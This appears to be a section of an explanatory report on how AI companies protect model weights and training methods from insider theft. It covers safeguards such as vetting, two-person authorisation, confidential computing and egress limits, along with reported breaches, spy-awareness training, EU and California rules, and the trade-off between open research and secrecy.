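### How safeguards interrupt a theft

Different safeguards work at different points in a theft, and many of them do much more for weights than for training methods.

| Safeguard | Step it can block | What it protects | Cost to researchers |
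|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Getting or keeping a sensitive job | Both | Slower hiring, less privacy |
| Routes for reporting approaches | Recruitment | Both | A little time |
| Separate access by project | Finding and reading secrets | Both, especially methods | Less learning from other teams |
| Two-person authorisation | Opening or copying protected files | Mainly weights | Waiting for approval |
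| Hardware that keeps weights encrypted in use | Reading weights from a machine | Weights | Harder debugging, less choice of hardware |
| Egress limits | Sending out large files | Weights | Slower movement of data and results |
| Exit checks | Leaving with copies | Files of both kinds | Losing access before the last day |

Suppose an intelligence service is interested in Lena Ortiz, an invented engineer who maintains training software at an AI company.

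Vetting is most useful before the company hires Ortiz. A check of her identity, work history and outside interests could reveal a false past or a hidden second job. But Ortiz passes honestly, because nobody has recruited her yet. A company can repeat the checks on staff in the most sensitive jobs. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists a trial of continuous vetting among the ambitious security projects the company was considering in February 2026. The trial was not one of the two projects Anthropic had begun by April, though the company may have pursued it separately.

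**A reporting route** lets Ortiz tell the security team when a consultancy offers her money for a harmless market overview, and her report may stop the theft. She is less likely to report the offer if she has already broken a rule, as David Zheng had at GE. A company can encourage her by treating early, voluntary disclosure leniently. In October 2024 Anthropic planned a programme to teach staff about insider risk and give them incentives to report it (Anthropic 2026).

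Separating access by project limits what a recruited insider can give away. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 20 secret projects. If everyone can read everything, one recruit exposes all 20 projects, and a state that wants a particular one has 1,000 possible sources. If each researcher can read only two projects, one recruit exposes two, and each project has on average 100 possible sources. The drawback is that a researcher may spend a month on an idea that another team has already found not to work. Anthropic's 2024 plan applied such limits to training techniques and settings as well as other sensitive material.

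**Two-person authorisation** stops Ortiz from opening the weights alone. Under the same plan, an employee who needed access would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and confirm the request with a physical security device. Access would be temporary and as narrow as possible. Such a device would also have made it harder for someone like Chen Wei-chieh, who used a colleague's account at TSMC, to log in as another person. The rule fails if the colleague approves every request without reading it. It is also impractical for protecting methods, because a researcher cannot ask permission each time she looks at her own results.

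**Confidential computing** uses hardware to protect model weights while they are in use. A computer normally has to decrypt a file before using it, so an administrator with enough control of the machine can copy the readable version from memory. With confidential computing, the processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the administrator can't read. A separate server releases the key only after the processor proves which software it is running. If Ortiz copies the memory or removes a disk, she gets data she can't use.

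An insider could still steal the weights if she persuaded the company to approve software that sends them out, so confidential computing hardware works best with two-person code review. Researchers would also need approved tools to inspect a model's internal workings. OpenAI mentions encryption in storage and in transit, but not in use. Anthropic's February list of candidate projects included a study of using confidential computing throughout model development, but the study was not one of the two projects the company began.

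**Egress limits** apply at the next step, when Ortiz tries to send a large file out. They can lengthen the transfer from hours to months, but a page describing a training method still gets through almost at once. OpenAI restricts outbound connections by default when it runs models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. The company has also reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights.

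**Exit checks** come last. When Ortiz resigns, the company can end her access, collect her devices and review what she recently opened, printed or sent, but it can't remove what she remembers. A short review can also miss earlier theft. Linwei Ding finished uploading Google's files in April 2023 and resigned in December, so a check of his last 30 days on Google's systems would have missed the uploads.

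Anthropic also planned to place fake model weights on its systems. Honest staff have little reason to open these files, so an alarm set off by opening one should rarely be false. But Ortiz would never set off the alarm if she took only the material she uses every day.

#### Measuring the cost

The most secure option is to keep weights and research on a network with no ordinary outside connection. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments and was running normal workloads in them to test how much productivity it would lose. It had put less effort into comparable physical security. It planned to run finished models in isolated environments in the near future.

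Anthropic has not published the productivity loss it measured, so how much the strictest measures reduce productivity is still mostly a matter of opinion. Its broader security drive gives some idea of the effort involved. From April 2026 it temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Some researchers left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security. OpenAI mobilised more than 250 people in its own security "code red", according to OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*.

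### Years of warnings at OpenAI

A Reuters investigation, carried by NDTV, reported that OpenAI gave its staff very wide access for years. Five people familiar with the matter said that some employees had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board even before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

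OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository (a monorepo), so anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the closed environments in which researchers test new models.

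In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. Aschenbrenner, who still worked there, had written an internal memo that year warning that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared the memo, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", with some board members after the breach.

OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository does not contain model weights or critical details of its models. The company now regularly reviews its internal tools and has restricted access to sensitive work. It said the 2023 hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. In August 2026, according to one source, the executive in charge of a new security initiative reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve security infrastructure.

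Both accounts can be largely true. The employees complained mainly about how widely the company shared its methods and code, while OpenAI's denial is firmest about model weights. Its explanation of the breach is reassuring about weights but less so about methods. Details of GPT-4 worth stealing were apparently in channels that every employee could read, so a recruited insider in any department could have read them without breaking in.

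The evidence that many OpenAI insiders could have taken valuable material is fairly strong. Five people gave Reuters similar accounts, and OpenAI disputed the sensitivity of what was in the repository more than the breadth of access to it. However, the sources are anonymous, and former staff may have quarrels with the company. Reuters' investigation contains no evidence that a foreign state recruited any of these insiders.

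### Access that outsiders and contractors obtained

In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. The firm said they then reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. In late October, another firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive model details. An Anthropic spokesperson described the data more narrowly, as including some business contact details and basic user account records.

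The two intrusions show how exposed the systems were, but not how often insiders steal, because neither involved a recruited employee. An intruder who takes over an employee's account can usually see whatever that employee can see, so a company that gives staff broad access can lose more to both hackers and recruited insiders.

A few Anthropic contractors at outside firms that label training data exploited a flaw to obtain a key for using the company's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. This access stayed open for several weeks, until Anthropic received an outside tip in April 2026 and contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors did not take model weights or reach customer data.

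Anthropic deserves credit for responding quickly, but it learned of the problem from a tip rather than from its own monitoring. Someone with such a key could try to distill the model, though they could not copy it.

### Training staff to notice spies

OpenAI has also tried to prepare employees for spies who might try to recruit them. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes a training scenario in which a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and gradually asks about work. OpenAI's leaders have warned that outsiders might offer staff money, eavesdrop on them in cafes or try to seduce them. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

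OpenAI tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the cleaners. These habits protect model weights much less than they protect methods and plans, which a stranger can overhear or read.

The training began before the FBI arrested Alfozan. Most of the reported advice concerns approaches by outsiders, so it would do little against an employee who had already decided to take information, though it might help colleagues notice odd behaviour. Neither OpenAI nor its competitors have published how many approaches their staff report, which would be the best evidence that training works.

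Commenting on the arrest, Randy Watt, who runs a firm that sells security assessments, told the Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He gave no data for that ratio.

### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can sign a Code of Practice to show how they comply. The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers by the American model evaluator METR, is based partly on the code. Its security measures for unreleased weights include encryption, limits on unmonitored internal access and protection against insider threats. OpenAI wrote its own governance framework partly to meet the same code, which is why that framework has a separate entry on insiders.

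The requirement does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. According to a later edition of METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), signatories also commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code defines as going beyond best practice. A company that changed nothing could therefore fall behind if its competitors adopted much better protection.

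California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies more on disclosure than on specific controls. It requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. It does not prescribe two-person authorisation or any particular limit on outbound data. A company can comply by publishing modest safeguards, but it must then follow them, and outsiders can compare its plans with its competitors'.

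In 2026, federal agencies acted mainly against individuals and companies, such as by charging Alfozan and sanctioning Ding's company. Neither those actions nor NIST's draft study of data centre threats requires developers to protect themselves against insiders.

The European and Californian rules on theft both focus on model weights. That fits their purpose, because a stolen model could be dangerous if someone removes its safeguards. A training method is less dangerous by itself, and trade secret law already gives its owner a reason to protect it. But the rules barely cover the code, documents and conversations that Reuters' sources worried about, which are closer to what insiders have taken in the known cases.

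### Open research or secrecy

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep their internal research culture fairly open. The field grew out of universities, where scientists discuss unfinished work, and many good researchers would not join a company that prevented this. The best argument for openness is that nobody can tell in advance which information each person will need.

Openness also lets employees check their own company. Anthropic shares its assessments of catastrophic risk with staff partly so that they can object if the public version leaves out something important. Until July 2026 it promised the unredacted version to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises that version to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest, because some of the information needs tighter control. The change makes a leak less likely but leaves fewer people able to notice a dangerous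 omission.

Supporters of secrecy reply that openness gives every recruited insider access to everyone's work. AI has strengthened their argument. An AI assistant can now find and explain the valuable part of a huge code base, which a thief once had to understand unaided. Whatever Alfozan's reasons for his alleged Codex queries, a tool that can search the whole company for any employee makes broad access much more dangerous.

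Competition makes companies reluctant to accept security rules that slow research. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If strict rules slow research by 10 per cent, after a year a company is about 1.2 months behind where it would otherwise have been. The delay is worthwhile if the rules prevent leaks that would have shortened the company's lead by more than 1.2 months. Nobody has published a good estimate of either number. Managers can easily see the delay, but they have to guess how much of their lead the rules protect.

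Anthropic and Google both argue that the strictest security works only if the whole industry adopts it. This is reasonable for catastrophic misuse, because a criminal who can't steal one company's model may steal another's. The argument is weaker for trade secrets, because a company that keeps its methods from a rival benefits even if every other developer leaks, so it has good reason to act alone.

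A developer can let staff discuss most research freely while limiting its few most valuable unreleased methods to the people working on them and letting almost nobody copy weights. OpenAI says it already separates its most sensitive code in this way. Deciding which ideas to restrict is the hard part, because a researcher may not recognise a breakthrough until she has already described it to many colleagues.
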